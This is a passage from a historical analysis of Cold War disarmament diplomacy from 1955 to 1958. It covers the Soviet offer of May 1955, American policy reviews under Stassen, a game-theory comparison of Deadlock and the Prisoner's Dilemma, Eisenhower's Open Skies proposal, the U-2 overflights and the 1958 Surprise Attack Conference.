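| Inspectors' access | Everything they need to see | Specified objects of control | Specified objects of control |

Moscow had shifted its position on the first three issues but not on the last two, which concerned inspection. In April, Britain and France had offered a compromise under which the nuclear ban would begin once states had made 75 percent of their conventional cuts. The United States and Canada had not endorsed it, because they were waiting to see how Moscow would respond.

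The offer also included a ban on nuclear tests in the first stage, which no great power had proposed before. Several other parts were much harder for the West to accept. The whole programme was to take two years, during which states would close all their bases abroad, the condition Nogee counted as a joker. The Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would deal with violations. The offer left many details to a world disarmament conference in 1956. By July the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had dropped both the two-year timetable and the demand to close foreign bases, so neither was essential to the offer.

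### Control posts and hidden bombs

Fixed control posts were to open in the first stage at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, to give warning if a state mobilized for a surprise attack. Western governments worried most about the Soviet army, which would have needed the railways to reinforce its divisions in East Germany. Inspectors at American ports and airfields could have warned Moscow that troops were leaving for Europe or that bombers were assembling.

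Bombers already at their bases, however, would have needed much less visible preparation than an army and could have taken off from an airfield without inspectors. The posts would therefore have given better warning of a ground invasion than of the nuclear attack both governments feared.

The proposal did not include mobile inspection teams, flights over Soviet territory, or early access to nuclear plants. The Soviet government argued that states distrusted one another too much to let foreigners into industrial and other facilities essential to their security. Even later, inspectors would have had unrestricted access only to specified objects of control, and only within the limits of their duties. They would have had no clear right to enter a laboratory that a government had left off the list.

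Moscow also admitted that a government could secretly make atomic and hydrogen bombs in ways "beyond the reach of international control", and said that a treaty claiming to prevent this would create "a false sense of security". Bulganin told a Warsaw Pact meeting the next day that it was possible "to have controllers, but not to exert control".

Western governments had been saying much the same for years. In March, American delegates had told the Subcommittee that nobody could fully account for past production of nuclear material, so it was doubtful that any foreseeable plan could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons. If inspectors checking factory records could be sure of the total only to within 5 percent, the United States could have hidden about 150 of its 3,057 warheads, and the Soviet Union about ten of its 200.

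So a treaty that relied on records would have given the United States more room to cheat than the Soviet Union. American officials were still right to worry, since ten hydrogen bombs could have destroyed ten cities and the United States would have had no legal means of nuclear retaliation.

Moscow admitted that bombs could be hidden but still proposed a complete ban, which Clemens and Griffiths call an inner contradiction. The Soviets answered that settling the main disputes of the Cold War and setting up the posts would create enough trust for inspectors to receive wider powers. Clemens and Griffiths think Moscow may instead have expected that enough trust would make wider inspection unnecessary. American negotiators wanted inspectors because they didn't trust the Soviet Union, so a plan that required trust before wider inspection was of little use to them.

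### The first Western reactions

Western delegates were pleased but a little suspicious. Jules Moch of France called the Soviet move "historic" because it repeated Western proposals, but added that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". Anthony Nutting, the British delegate, thought it "a significant advance".

James Wadsworth, the American delegate, said on 11 May that the Soviet Union had "reversed its line" and was using ideas like those the West had put forward for many years. According to SIPRI, he welcomed this but warned that the Soviet inspection proposals still seemed to "fall short of the minimum safety requirements". In another remark, which Clemens and Griffiths date to 12 May, he said he was "gratified" that Moscow had largely accepted Western concepts.

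Wadsworth said on 18 May, while explaining why the United States wanted to adjourn, that the gaps between the two sides seemed to have narrowed "to a measurable degree". The Western governments had invited Moscow to a summit on 10 May, the day of the Soviet offer, and apparently thought the meeting might change the terms of discussion. The Soviet delegation protested that the Subcommittee should keep working to give the leaders the basis of an agreement. The West had the votes, and the talks stopped two months before the summit opened.

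Adjourning before a summit isn't suspicious in itself, but the American government had another reason not to continue. It was reconsidering whether it still wanted the disarmament plan that Moscow had just moved toward, which Wadsworth could hardly have said in public.

### The review in Washington

In March Eisenhower had made Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, his special assistant for disarmament. Stassen presented his review to the National Security Council (NSC) on 26 May. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), nobody raised the Soviet offer in the discussion, although Evangelista notes that Stassen's written report dealt with it.

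Stassen recommended that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. He wanted a first agreement with the Soviet Union, lasting perhaps five or ten years, that would stop both sides from developing further means of delivering the weapons. Each government would give advance notice of flights, troop movements and submarine activity. If inspectors discovered an unannounced movement, that would be good evidence of hostile intent. The United States would keep its "great nuclear capability" throughout.

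Washington was therefore losing interest in the nuclear ban just as Moscow accepted the Western timetable for it. But Stassen wanted inspection to give warning of a surprise attack, which was close to the Soviet reasoning about control posts. The two governments agreed more on this than on disarmament, and inspectors at railway junctions and airfields would have fitted easily into his plan.

Eisenhower broadly agreed with Stassen that banning the weapons was unlikely to remove the danger. He wanted more emphasis on controlling aircraft, submarines and missiles, and he thought an international commission should be able to put radar stations anywhere in any country. He also worried that if Washington's ideas leaked, the Russians would treat them as a starting point and press for further concessions. His concern about his bargaining position suggests that he had not already decided against any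 agreement.

Vice President Nixon pointed out that the plan would eventually have to include China, whose government the United States did not recognize. Stassen thought this could wait, because the United States would still have so many nuclear weapons that a few Soviet bombs smuggled to China would not matter much.

The Council asked the departments for their views by 1 July, and Stassen's staff spent June consulting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Joint Chiefs objected in a memorandum of 16 June, and Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, sent Eisenhower a memorandum with his own objections on 28 June. Eisenhower heard what was in it the next day, according to a handwritten note on Wilson's memorandum, which the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* reproduces. The Council met on 30 June to decide.

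Evangelista relies on both memoranda to conclude that Washington did not want an agreement. Officials refused in 1982 to declassify much of Wilson's memorandum, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989. The Joint Chiefs and Wilson were objecting to Stassen's plan, not the Soviet one. Stassen's plan would have let the United States keep its nuclear weapons, so they would presumably have liked the Soviet offer even less.

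The Pentagon did not speak for the whole government, though. Evangelista contrasts its position with that of John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state. The Council's decision of 30 June committed the United States to "actively seek" an international system for regulating and reducing armed forces, according to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, which the Council's executive secretary circulated later with a proposed revision of disarmament policy. Taken literally, this is evidence against the idea that Washington wanted no agreement. But every department could accept this wording, because it doesn't say how large the reductions should be or when they should begin.

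Stassen was more candid six months later, when he dined alone with Dulles on 30 December. According to Dulles's record, the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Stassen said his group had become convinced that substantial disarmament "would not really be in the interest of the United States". He said the best goal was to stabilize forces at about their present level, because the Soviet Union could rearm more quickly if both sides went lower. Dulles replied that if this was really the American position, they would have to think hard about how to present it publicly.

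Stassen was in charge of disarmament policy and was speaking privately to the secretary of state, so this is about as direct as such evidence gets. But he was speaking in December, about a conclusion his group had reached by then and may not have held as firmly in May.

### The reservation of September 1955

After the adjournment in May, the Subcommittee's five delegations met again in New York from 29 August to 7 October 1955 and held further sessions in 1956 and 1957. SIPRI is therefore mistaken in writing that the negotiations "were never resumed". However, the United States did not resume its support for the plan it had been defending in the spring.

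On 6 September Stassen announced that the United States was placing a "reservation" on all its positions from before the Geneva summit. The American government no longer considered itself bound by its old proposals, though it did not reject them outright. Even if a Soviet delegate accepted the Western ceiling of 1.5 million men, he would not know whether the United States still supported it. Stassen and the other Western delegates continued to argue for the control measures their leaders had proposed at Geneva, including Eisenhower's plan for aerial photography, and asked for more research on how to make control work.

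The timing makes the American case for the change look weaker than it was. Moscow had said in May that inspectors could not find hidden bombs. If so, the United States could reasonably ask how anyone would verify a nuclear ban before it promised to carry one out. But the United States had known about the problem in March, when it was still sponsoring a plan to eliminate the weapons. It withdrew its support only after Moscow had come closer to accepting the plan.

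UN delegates disagreed about what had gone wrong. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955), one delegate said that the Soviet offer had been a significant advance but lacked adequate guarantees that states would disarm. He had repeatedly asked Moscow to accept a control organ with enough power and had received no reply. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955), held the next day, a speaker recalled that the delegates had largely agreed on force levels and stages until a new approach, based on the technical difficulty of supervising nuclear disarmament, became the main source of controversy.

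Later that month the General Assembly passed a Western resolution by 56 votes to 7, over Soviet bloc opposition. The resolution gave priority to confidence-building measures, naming both Eisenhower's aerial inspection and Bulganin's control posts. Soviet amendments would have stressed how close the two sides had come on troop levels and the nuclear ban.

When the United States asked for the higher ceiling of 2.5 million men in 1956, the British delegate denied that the West had retreated. According to a published United Nations record, he said that the figure applied only to the first stage and that the West would negotiate the final one. He accused Moscow of retreating instead, because its latest plan left out nuclear disarmament. He had a point about the Soviet plan, but his defence of the Western one is less convincing, since a ceiling still open to negotiation is worth much less than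 one a government has already proposed.

### Deadlock and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Evangelista argues that the 1955 negotiations were a game of Deadlock rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the American government did not want an agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is often used to describe arms negotiations, both players would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The two games differ only in how a government ranks the two middle outcomes. In the table, 4 is a government's favourite outcome and 1 is the worst.

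| Outcome for a government | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and the other side disarms | 4 | 4 |
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 3 |
| It disarms and the other side arms | 1 | 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had made a strategy called Tit-for-Tat famous as a way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. We can see how it works by treating the ranks as points and using *w* for the probability of another round.

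A government that always disarms when facing Tit-for-Tat earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). If it always arms, it earns 4 points in the first round, while the other side is still disarming, and 2 in every round after that, for an expected total of 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Disarming does at least as well when *w* is 1/2 or more. If the relationship is likely enough to continue, the loss of future cooperation outweighs the gain from cheating.

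In Deadlock the same government earns 2 points a round by disarming. If it arms, it earns 4 points in the first round and 3 in each later one, so arming is better in every round, whatever the value of *w*. The other side's threat to resume arming has no effect, because the government would rather have both sides arm than both disarm.

With perfect inspection, nobody could cheat without immediate discovery, so the one-sided outcomes would disappear and each government would choose between both disarming and both arming. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both disarming is worth 3 and both arming is worth 2, so inspection makes agreement possible. In Deadlock the payoffs are reversed, and a government would refuse even a treaty it could verify completely. It might still demand inspection in public, because inspection would be a more respectable reason for refusing than a preference for arming.

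One government with Deadlock preferences is enough to prevent an agreement. From outside, the result looks like a failure caused by distrust, so Evangelista needed internal American documents to tell which had happened. He uses the case to criticize Tit-for-Tat for treating a state as a single player and ignoring domestic groups that want more weapons. He also criticizes GRIT, a strategy of making small conciliatory gestures to reduce tension, because it assumes that the obstacle is leaders' mistaken suspicion. A gesture can correct a mistake about Soviet intentions, but it won't persuade a government that prefers to keep its weapons anyway.

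Evangelista is persuasive that Deadlock describes American policy on substantial disarmament, but it fits American policy as a whole less well. Stassen wanted to stabilize forces at their existing level, and such an agreement would still have limited what each side could build. He would go no lower because the Soviet Union could rearm faster, and he feared this would leave the United States with the worst outcome in the table. If inspectors could have given enough warning of Soviet rearmament, he might have ranked mutual disarmament higher. American officials also disagreed with one another, so giving their government a single ranking repeats some of the simplification that Evangelista objects to in Tit-for-Tat.

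### What Moscow may have wanted

American reluctance doesn't prove that the Soviet offer was sincere. Bloomfield and colleagues consider two explanations without choosing between them. Moscow may have used disarmament purely as a tactic to reduce tension with the West, without intending to accept significant inspection, or fear of nuclear war may have made arms control attractive in its own right. Bechhoefer, the former State Department official who criticized Baruch's attack on the veto, thought that Soviet aims were partly tactical.

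Moscow had several tactical reasons to make an offer in May 1955. West Germany had joined NATO days earlier, and closing foreign bases would have weakened the alliance. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may also have wanted to improve the atmosphere before the summit. The offer was useful as publicity too. The full text appeared in New York that year as a 12-page pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), with "strict international control and inspection" in its subtitle, though Moscow had ruled out much of what the West meant by those words.

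The Soviet delegation wanted to continue negotiating in May, when it could have ended the talks with a propaganda victory. It had also offered to admit inspectors in the first stage, an important concession from a government that had insisted on disarmament before control. Khrushchev's recollection that he and Zhukov would accept inspectors near the borders is some evidence that the offer was serious. It doesn't exactly match the proposal, which put posts at railway junctions, because many important Soviet junctions were far from any border. If Khrushchev remembered correctly, the two sides might have agreed on the posts and then argued about where to put them.

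Soviet leadership records from the spring of 1955 could settle the question. The minutes of the meetings at which the Presidium, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, approved the offer might show whether the leaders discussed what to do if the West accepted. The delegation's secret instructions would show whether it had permission to concede more on access, as American test-ban negotiators later had on the number of inspections. Defence Ministry papers could be even more revealing. If Moscow expected foreign inspectors within a year, someone on the General Staff should have been working out which junctions and airfields they could visit, and what to move out of sight before they arrived.

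## Eisenhower's Open Skies offer and the Soviet refusal

Ten weeks after Moscow offered control posts at railway junctions and airfields, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at the Geneva summit. The plan would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. Eisenhower thought this would protect both countries against surprise attack, while Khrushchev thought it would mainly help their intelligence services. Both could have been right, because a photograph of an airfield shows whether bombers are getting ready to leave and also where to bomb them.

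### What Eisenhower proposed

The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* includes the speech Eisenhower gave on 21 July 1955. He proposed that the two governments first give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would then provide facilities for the other's reconnaissance aircraft, whose crews could take as many pictures as they liked and carry them home to study. Each side could have used the photographs to check the other's blueprint. If the Soviets listed 30 bomber bases and an American crew photographed a thirty-first, the United States would know that the list was false.

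Eisenhower proposed no cuts in weapons. The United States would reduce its forces only after testing an inspection system, and only as far as that system could guarantee results.

At the same session, Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, suggested a narrower plan in which joint teams would inspect the forces on either side of the line dividing Europe, to an agreed depth. The teams could have watched the armies most likely to fight each other without going near the bomber bases in the Soviet interior.

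### The Quantico panel

American leaders remembered Pearl Harbor, and hydrogen bombs had made a surprise attack far more dangerous. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Eisenhower a report on the threat and urged him to improve American intelligence.

The idea of mutual flights came from a different group. In June, Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's special assistants, assembled eleven specialists as the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, quotes the letter in which the panel's chairman, the economist Walt Rostow, reported on its six days of meetings. The panel had looked for "methods of exploiting Communist bloc vulnerabilities", and one of its suggestions was a convention allowing aircraft of any nationality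 to fly over any country for peaceful purposes.

Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, an army officer's memorandum on the panel's findings, objected to the premise that Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of American strength. Corso thought the communist armies were too large for this to be true. But if the premise was correct, the panel's members had good reason to expect the Soviets to refuse Open Skies, since a government that fears a stronger enemy is unlikely to reveal its airfields.

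On 12 July Rockefeller brought Secretary of State Dulles a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". According to the State Department record of their meeting, Dulles questioned whether the president should get such advice from outside the department.

A week later Harold Stassen, the disarmament adviser, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined Rockefeller in a telegram from Paris recommending the flights to Eisenhower. The Joint Chiefs had objected to Stassen's own disarmament plan only a month before. Radford may have found Open Skies easier to accept because it required no cuts and would provide photographs of the Soviet Union.

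### The Soviet replies

Bulganin, who chaired the session, said that the leaders' statements would help reach a solution on disarmament. Khrushchev was much blunter at the buffet afterwards. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the flights would only let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. The plan would leave existing weapons in place, and he thought it even allowed for an increase.

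Eisenhower then told Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, that during the war he would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower said that such knowledge would be reassuring in peacetime, but his example was awkward because wartime commanders wanted the photographs so that they could attack those positions.

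Eisenhower gave a more dramatic account of the evening a week later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He said that Khrushchev had called the plan mainly a propaganda move and asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. Eisenhower said he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if Moscow accepted his, and that Khrushchev "ran out" without answering. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, was there that evening, but his notes don't mention this exchange. They record Khrushchev saying that he believed Eisenhower was sincere.

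On 4 August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography would have little real effect because both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it liked. He also complained that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries. McDonnell treats this speech as the official rejection, but Bulganin was less definite when he closed the session. *The Geneva problems*, a Soviet article that a Canadian newspaper reprinted that September, quotes him as promising that his government would continue to give the proposal "close and serious study".

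Khrushchev's and Bulganin's objections can be partly reconciled, although they seem to contradict each other. An aircraft that could see nothing important would be little use for spying. But the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Luncheon* (1955) records that on 20 July Eisenhower himself had told Zhukov that no inspector could find 500 hidden atomic bombs, but that nobody could hide airfields or missile factories. Aerial photographs would therefore have shown an attacker many of his targets without showing whether the other side had given up its bombs.

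Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September, objecting that the proposal did not cover American bases abroad and contained nothing about reducing weapons. The first objection was strong because many American bombers would have attacked from Britain or North Africa. Soviet crews photographing only the United States would have missed some of the airfields that worried Moscow most. On 7 October the United States proposed extending the flights to other countries, including those where it had bases.

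Eisenhower was recovering from a heart attack when he answered the letter. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955), dated 11 October, he said he was encouraged that Bulganin was considering the idea so fully and hoped they could agree on it, though "not as a cure-all". He also offered to accept the Soviet ground control teams if the Soviets accepted the flights.

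In November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, said Moscow could consider aerial photography at the final stage of disarmament, which was the usual Soviet sequence. On 29 December Khrushchev criticized Open Skies before the Supreme Soviet, arguing much as he had at the buffet that it would not stop the arms race. Bulganin declined again in a letter of 1 February 1956. Later that year Eisenhower complained to Bulganin that he had suggested the flights only "as a first step" and that Moscow had rejected even that.

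In November 1956 Moscow offered to consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the dividing line in Europe. The offer was one-sided, because the zone would have covered much of NATO's territory in Europe but hardly any Soviet territory. Still, it suggests that the main Soviet objection was to aircraft over the Soviet interior.

### Equal access and unequal danger

In 1955 the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in both aircraft and warheads. Strategic Air Command, the US Air Force's long-range nuclear force, had roughly 1,300 bombers by the end of the year. More than 1,000 were B-47s, medium-range jets that could reach the Soviet Union from foreign bases or by refuelling in the air. Soviet factories had built about 850 Tu-4s, copies of an American wartime bomber, but these could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight. The first Soviet bombers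 with intercontinental range were just entering service.

American planners lacked information about their targets. McDonnell notes that American aircraft flying along the Soviet border could take photographs at an angle and record radio signals, but could cover little of the interior. For much of it, analysts still relied on captured German wartime photographs and interviews with returning prisoners. SIPRI quotes an account of Strategic Air Command's growing target list, which attributes part of the growth to poor intelligence that "encouraged creative guesswork". A planner who suspected an airfield near a town might add it to the list without knowing whether it had any bombers.

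Soviet planners could find targets in the United States much more easily. Over breakfast with Eden on 20 July, Eisenhower said that the Russians already knew where American installations were, so he would lose nothing by allowing flights. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955), he cited the Smyth report, the US government's 1945 history of the atomic bomb project, which he said contained a plan of the Hanford plutonium plant that was "a perfect bomber's map". A Soviet attaché could also buy detailed American maps and read about air bases in local newspapers.

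A simple calculation shows why equal flights would not have had equal effects. In a surprise attack, a country can hit no more bases than it can find, and no more than its bombers can reach. This table uses invented figures and assumes that each side has 50 bomber bases and that every attack succeeds.

| | US attack on the Soviet Union | Soviet attack on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bases the attacker has the forces to hit | 50 | 10 |
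| Bases it can find without Open Skies | 25 | 45 |
| Bases it can find with Open Skies | 50 | 50 |
| Bases that escape without Open Skies | 25 | 40 |
| Bases that escape with Open Skies | 0 | 40 |

Both sides learn the location of every base, but only the United States can use the extra information in an attack, because the Soviet Union already knows about more bases than it can hit. In a real attack, crews would miss some targets and some of the defender's bombers would take off in time, but the United States would still gain more from the information as long as it was short of known targets and the Soviet Union was short of bombers.

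At the National Security Council on 28 July, Dulles said that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain that retaliation would not destroy it, and that Open Skies could prevent war by making a surprise attack impossible. His argument unintentionally supported the Soviet case, because in 1955 only the United States was close to having that certainty, and the main thing it lacked was the information the flights would have supplied.

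The flights could still have reassured both governments. An attack by hundreds of bombers would have required tankers and support crews to move forward, and photographs might have shown this. Zhukov told Eisenhower at lunch that his country did not want "a repetition of 1941", when Germany had invaded by surprise, so Moscow wanted warning too. However, photographs of parked bombers could be out of date within days, while the locations of runways would stay useful for years. If the agreement had broken down after a year, neither side would have had further warning from the flights, but the Americans would still have known the locations of Soviet airfields.

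Aerial photographs could have calmed American fears of a Soviet attack while making an American attack easier, which was reason enough for a cautious Soviet leader to refuse. This doesn't prove that Khrushchev refused for that reason. At Geneva he said that both intelligence services would benefit, and did not mention that his country was much weaker, which he admitted only in his memoirs.

### Whether Eisenhower wanted a refusal

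SIPRI reports that many people believe Eisenhower made the offer knowing that Moscow would reject it. After leaving office, Eisenhower himself told an interviewer that he had been sure the Soviets would not accept. In his 1982 history of the proposal, Rostow presented it as serious, but he was hardly a neutral judge because the idea came from his own panel.

Open Skies was useful as propaganda because it gave the United States a peace proposal of its own while it was resisting a popular Soviet proposal to ban nuclear weapons. At the breakfast on 20 July, Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, warned that Moscow would win over world opinion with its simple "Ban the Bomb" slogan. Dulles later told the National Security Council that his delegation had kept the ban out of the summit's directive without the public noticing. He said Washington now had time to prepare public opinion so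 that nobody could portray its opposition to the ban as opposition to disarmament.

The Americans also wanted the offer to come as a surprise. Eisenhower and his closest advisers agreed to keep it from the rest of their delegation, and they gave the British and French only hints. The United States had no detailed plan for the flights when Eisenhower spoke. A week later Stassen said his staff were working on one, and the United States submitted an outline on 30 August.

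McDonnell also thinks Eisenhower probably used his lunch with Zhukov to manoeuvre the Soviet side into rejecting something it had already favoured. Eisenhower asked whether inspection of large installations would be politically possible in the Soviet Union, and Zhukov said it would be "entirely possible", but neither man used the word "overflight". McDonnell's reading is possible, though McDonnell admits that Eisenhower never explained himself. Zhukov also told Eisenhower repeatedly that the main thing was to reduce forces, so Zhukov's later support for Khrushchev was not much of a reversal.

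Eisenhower probably wasn't hoping for a refusal, because he later made the offer easier to accept. After Bulganin complained about overseas bases, the United States offered to include them, and it was also willing to accept the control posts the Soviets had proposed. Privately, Eisenhower told the National Security Council to keep pushing the proposal, even if that meant accepting some Soviet inspection ideas. At the same meeting, Dulles said they should not treat it as "a propaganda stunt".

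These concessions came while Washington was putting its earlier disarmament proposals on hold, so it was offering more inspection and less disarmament, the combination Moscow had always refused. But Soviet acceptance would have given Eisenhower better intelligence and perhaps less reason to fear an attack, while a refusal would have embarrassed Moscow. McDonnell concludes that Eisenhower wanted a quick propaganda gain and would also have honoured the agreement. The records support this better than they support the idea that he wanted Moscow to refuse.

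### What the U-2 flights showed

Eisenhower also sought aerial photographs without Soviet consent. In November 1954 he had approved the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters, and it first flew in August 1955. In January 1956 the US Air Force also began releasing balloons with cameras to drift across the Soviet Union. It launched about 500 and recovered fewer than 50. The Soviet government protested and displayed some of the captured equipment.

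A U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956 and photographed the area around Leningrad. Another flew over Moscow the next day. By May 1960 the CIA had sent about two dozen flights over Soviet territory. These flights give some indication of how Open Skies might have affected American fears.

The CIA's history of the programme, by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach, quotes an assessment that the agency's Herbert Miller wrote within two weeks of the first flight. The pictures showed fighters lined up in rows, bombers parked in the open without camouflage, and anti-aircraft guns lying level rather than pointing at the sky. Miller took this as a sign that the country was not preparing for war. But the same film showed airfields that the Americans had not known about, which could be added to a target list.

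The U-2 flights did most to calm American fears about bombers. In the mid-1950s, American estimates had projected at least 600 Soviet intercontinental bombers by about 1960. Pictures of the main bomber bases showed far fewer bombers than analysts had expected, so the analysts lowered their forecasts. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 at the end of the decade. Eisenhower could resist some of the pressure to build more American bombers because he had seen the evidence.

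Eisenhower could not show the aerial photographs to the public without admitting that he was violating Soviet airspace. Critics kept accusing him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles. If Moscow had agreed to Open Skies, he could have published the photographs, which might have calmed Congress as well as the White House. They would also have exposed Khrushchev's bluffs publicly.

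Two dozen secret U-2 flights in four years were a poor substitute for regular flights by both sides. They provide some evidence of how photographs could change American estimates, but not of whether an agreed exchange would have built trust. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union after it had the pictures, but this is weak evidence about the danger Open Skies posed in 1955, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the country and the Soviet Union had more weapons to retaliate with by the late 1950s.

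Soviet radar tracked the U-2 from its first flight over the Soviet Union, although the CIA had hoped it would not. Moscow protested on 10 July 1956, wrongly describing the intruder as a twin-engined bomber, and Eisenhower suspended the flights for a time. Khrushchev had no weapon that could reach the planes, and he said little in public about later flights. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers near Sverdlovsk. At a summit in Paris two weeks later, Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the meeting collapsed.

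Any government would object to uninvited military aircraft, whether or not their photographs helped an attacker, so Soviet anger at American overflights doesn't show what Moscow feared most. Eisenhower told his advisers in 1959 that nothing would make him ask for a declaration of war more quickly than Soviet planes violating American airspace.

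## The 1958 Surprise Attack Conference

In 1956 and 1957 the Soviet Union and the United States bargained over a smaller version of Open Skies. Aircraft would at first photograph only agreed zones, and each government preferred zones that exposed more of the other side's forces than of its own. In November 1958 both sent delegations to Geneva to study how inspection could give warning of a surprise attack. They met for more than five weeks without agreeing on what to discuss.

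### The zones of 1956–58

The European zone that Moscow had offered in November 1956 was centred on the line between the two alliances, which ran through Germany. Its western half included the Low Countries and most of France and reached London, while its eastern half ended near the Polish–Soviet border. Moscow made the offer two weeks after its army had crushed the Hungarian uprising, and NATO treated the offer partly as publicity. *Soviet Declaration on Disarmament* (Ismay, 1956), a summary that the alliance's secretary general sent to members, had a separate part on the declaration's propaganda angles.

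On 30 April 1957 the Soviet delegation proposed a zone in Europe and another covering parts of Siberia and the United States. Stassen rejected both on 31 May in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*. By his figures, the second zone would have opened 32 percent of the Soviet Union and 77 percent of the United States to inspection. The Soviet share was roughly the land east of Lake Baikal, which included the naval base at Vladivostok but none of the nuclear test sites. Stassen complained that the American share, nearly everything west of the Mississippi, contained the American test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases.

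The offer was fair in terms of area, though. Including Alaska, 77 percent of the United States is about 7.2 million square kilometres, and so is 32 percent of the Soviet Union. Stassen wanted the two sides to open similar areas and similar percentages of their territory. The Soviet Union was more than twice as large as the United States, so no pair of zones inside the two countries could have met both conditions. Adding Canada to the Western side, as Stassen wanted, made it nearly possible.

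| Proposal | Zone in Europe | Zone in Asia and North America |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, November 1956 | 800 km either side of the line between the alliances | None |
| Soviet Union, April 1957 | Too far south and west for Washington | 32% of the Soviet Union and 77% of the United States |
| Stassen in London, spring 1957 | Centred on the area of Vienna and Stockholm | Parts of Siberia, Alaska and Canada |
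| Stassen in Washington, early 1958 | From about 3° to 28° east, or roughly Ghent to Minsk | Eastern Siberia, the Arctic, western Canada and the north-western United States |
| Soviet Union, November 1958 | 800 km either side of the line between the alliances | Eastern Siberia, the western half of the United States, Iran, Japan and Okinawa |

The inspection zones that the Soviet Union proposed in 1956 and 1958 left out Moscow, the Urals and the range in Kazakhstan where it tested its long-range missiles. Stassen asked for the European zone to move "to the east and to the north", which would have brought in more Soviet territory. In August 1957 the Western governments proposed a zone that reached the Urals, and the Soviet government rejected it.

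Soviet officials suspected that Washington wanted more from inspection than warning of an attack, and they were right. According to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957), Stassen told Secretary of State Dulles that a first agreement could advance four American aims, including "a beginning of the opening up of the Soviet Union". Stassen also thought that Soviet leaders saw dangers to their regime in admitting inspectors and had not decided how much inspection they could accept. This was his impression, but it fits the view that Moscow was protecting its political system as well as its weapons.

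The division of Germany was a further difficulty. Stassen had defined his European zone by latitude and longitude to avoid measuring it from the line between East and West Germany, which the West German government did not accept as a border. The Soviet zones started from that line. Stassen then gave his memorandum to Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate, before the allies had seen it. The British and West Germans protested, and Washington reprimanded him.

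### Generals and scientists

In a letter to Eisenhower on 2 July 1958, Khrushchev proposed talks on surprise attack. CIA analysts thought Moscow might use the subject to build pressure for a summit and to tie measures against surprise attack to a ban on nuclear weapons.

Ten countries attended, five from each alliance. TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958) lists 19 Eastern delegates, including eight generals and three less senior officers. The rest seem to have been diplomats, with no scientists among them. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, led the Eastern delegates. The American delegation, under the former deputy defence secretary William Foster, included George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, and the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner.

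The United States sent scientists partly because Eastern and Western experts meeting in Geneva that summer had agreed on a system for detecting nuclear tests. A technical meeting also committed neither side to reducing forces. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which prepared the American side, had been asked for an analysis to help with "discussions (not negotiations)".

The Soviet government rejected this approach in a note delivered on the opening day, saying that studying surprise attack was useless unless the two sides also took certain steps toward disarmament. Kuznetsov listed those steps in his opening speech. They included a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closing of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. Moscow radio's English service complained the same day that Foster talked of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack instead of "preventing"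 it.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish disarmament, which significantly lowers the level of arms, from arms control, which makes an accidental or miscalculated war less likely. The West had come to discuss arms control. Moscow responded with its usual charge of espionage, and other Soviet broadcasts that week accused Washington of using the conference to learn about Soviet rockets.

### What each side put on the table

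The Western papers examined how inspectors could observe missiles, bombers and ground forces and tell routine activity from preparations for an attack. They did not propose reducing any of these forces.

The Soviet paper of 28 November described for the first time how the control posts Moscow had been offering since 1955 would work. Twenty-eight posts would be in Warsaw Pact countries, including six in the Soviet Union. Another 54 would be in the countries of NATO and its Middle Eastern partner, the Baghdad Pact, including six in the United States. Each post would have three or four officers from each side, and the host country would supply the head of the post and the support staff.

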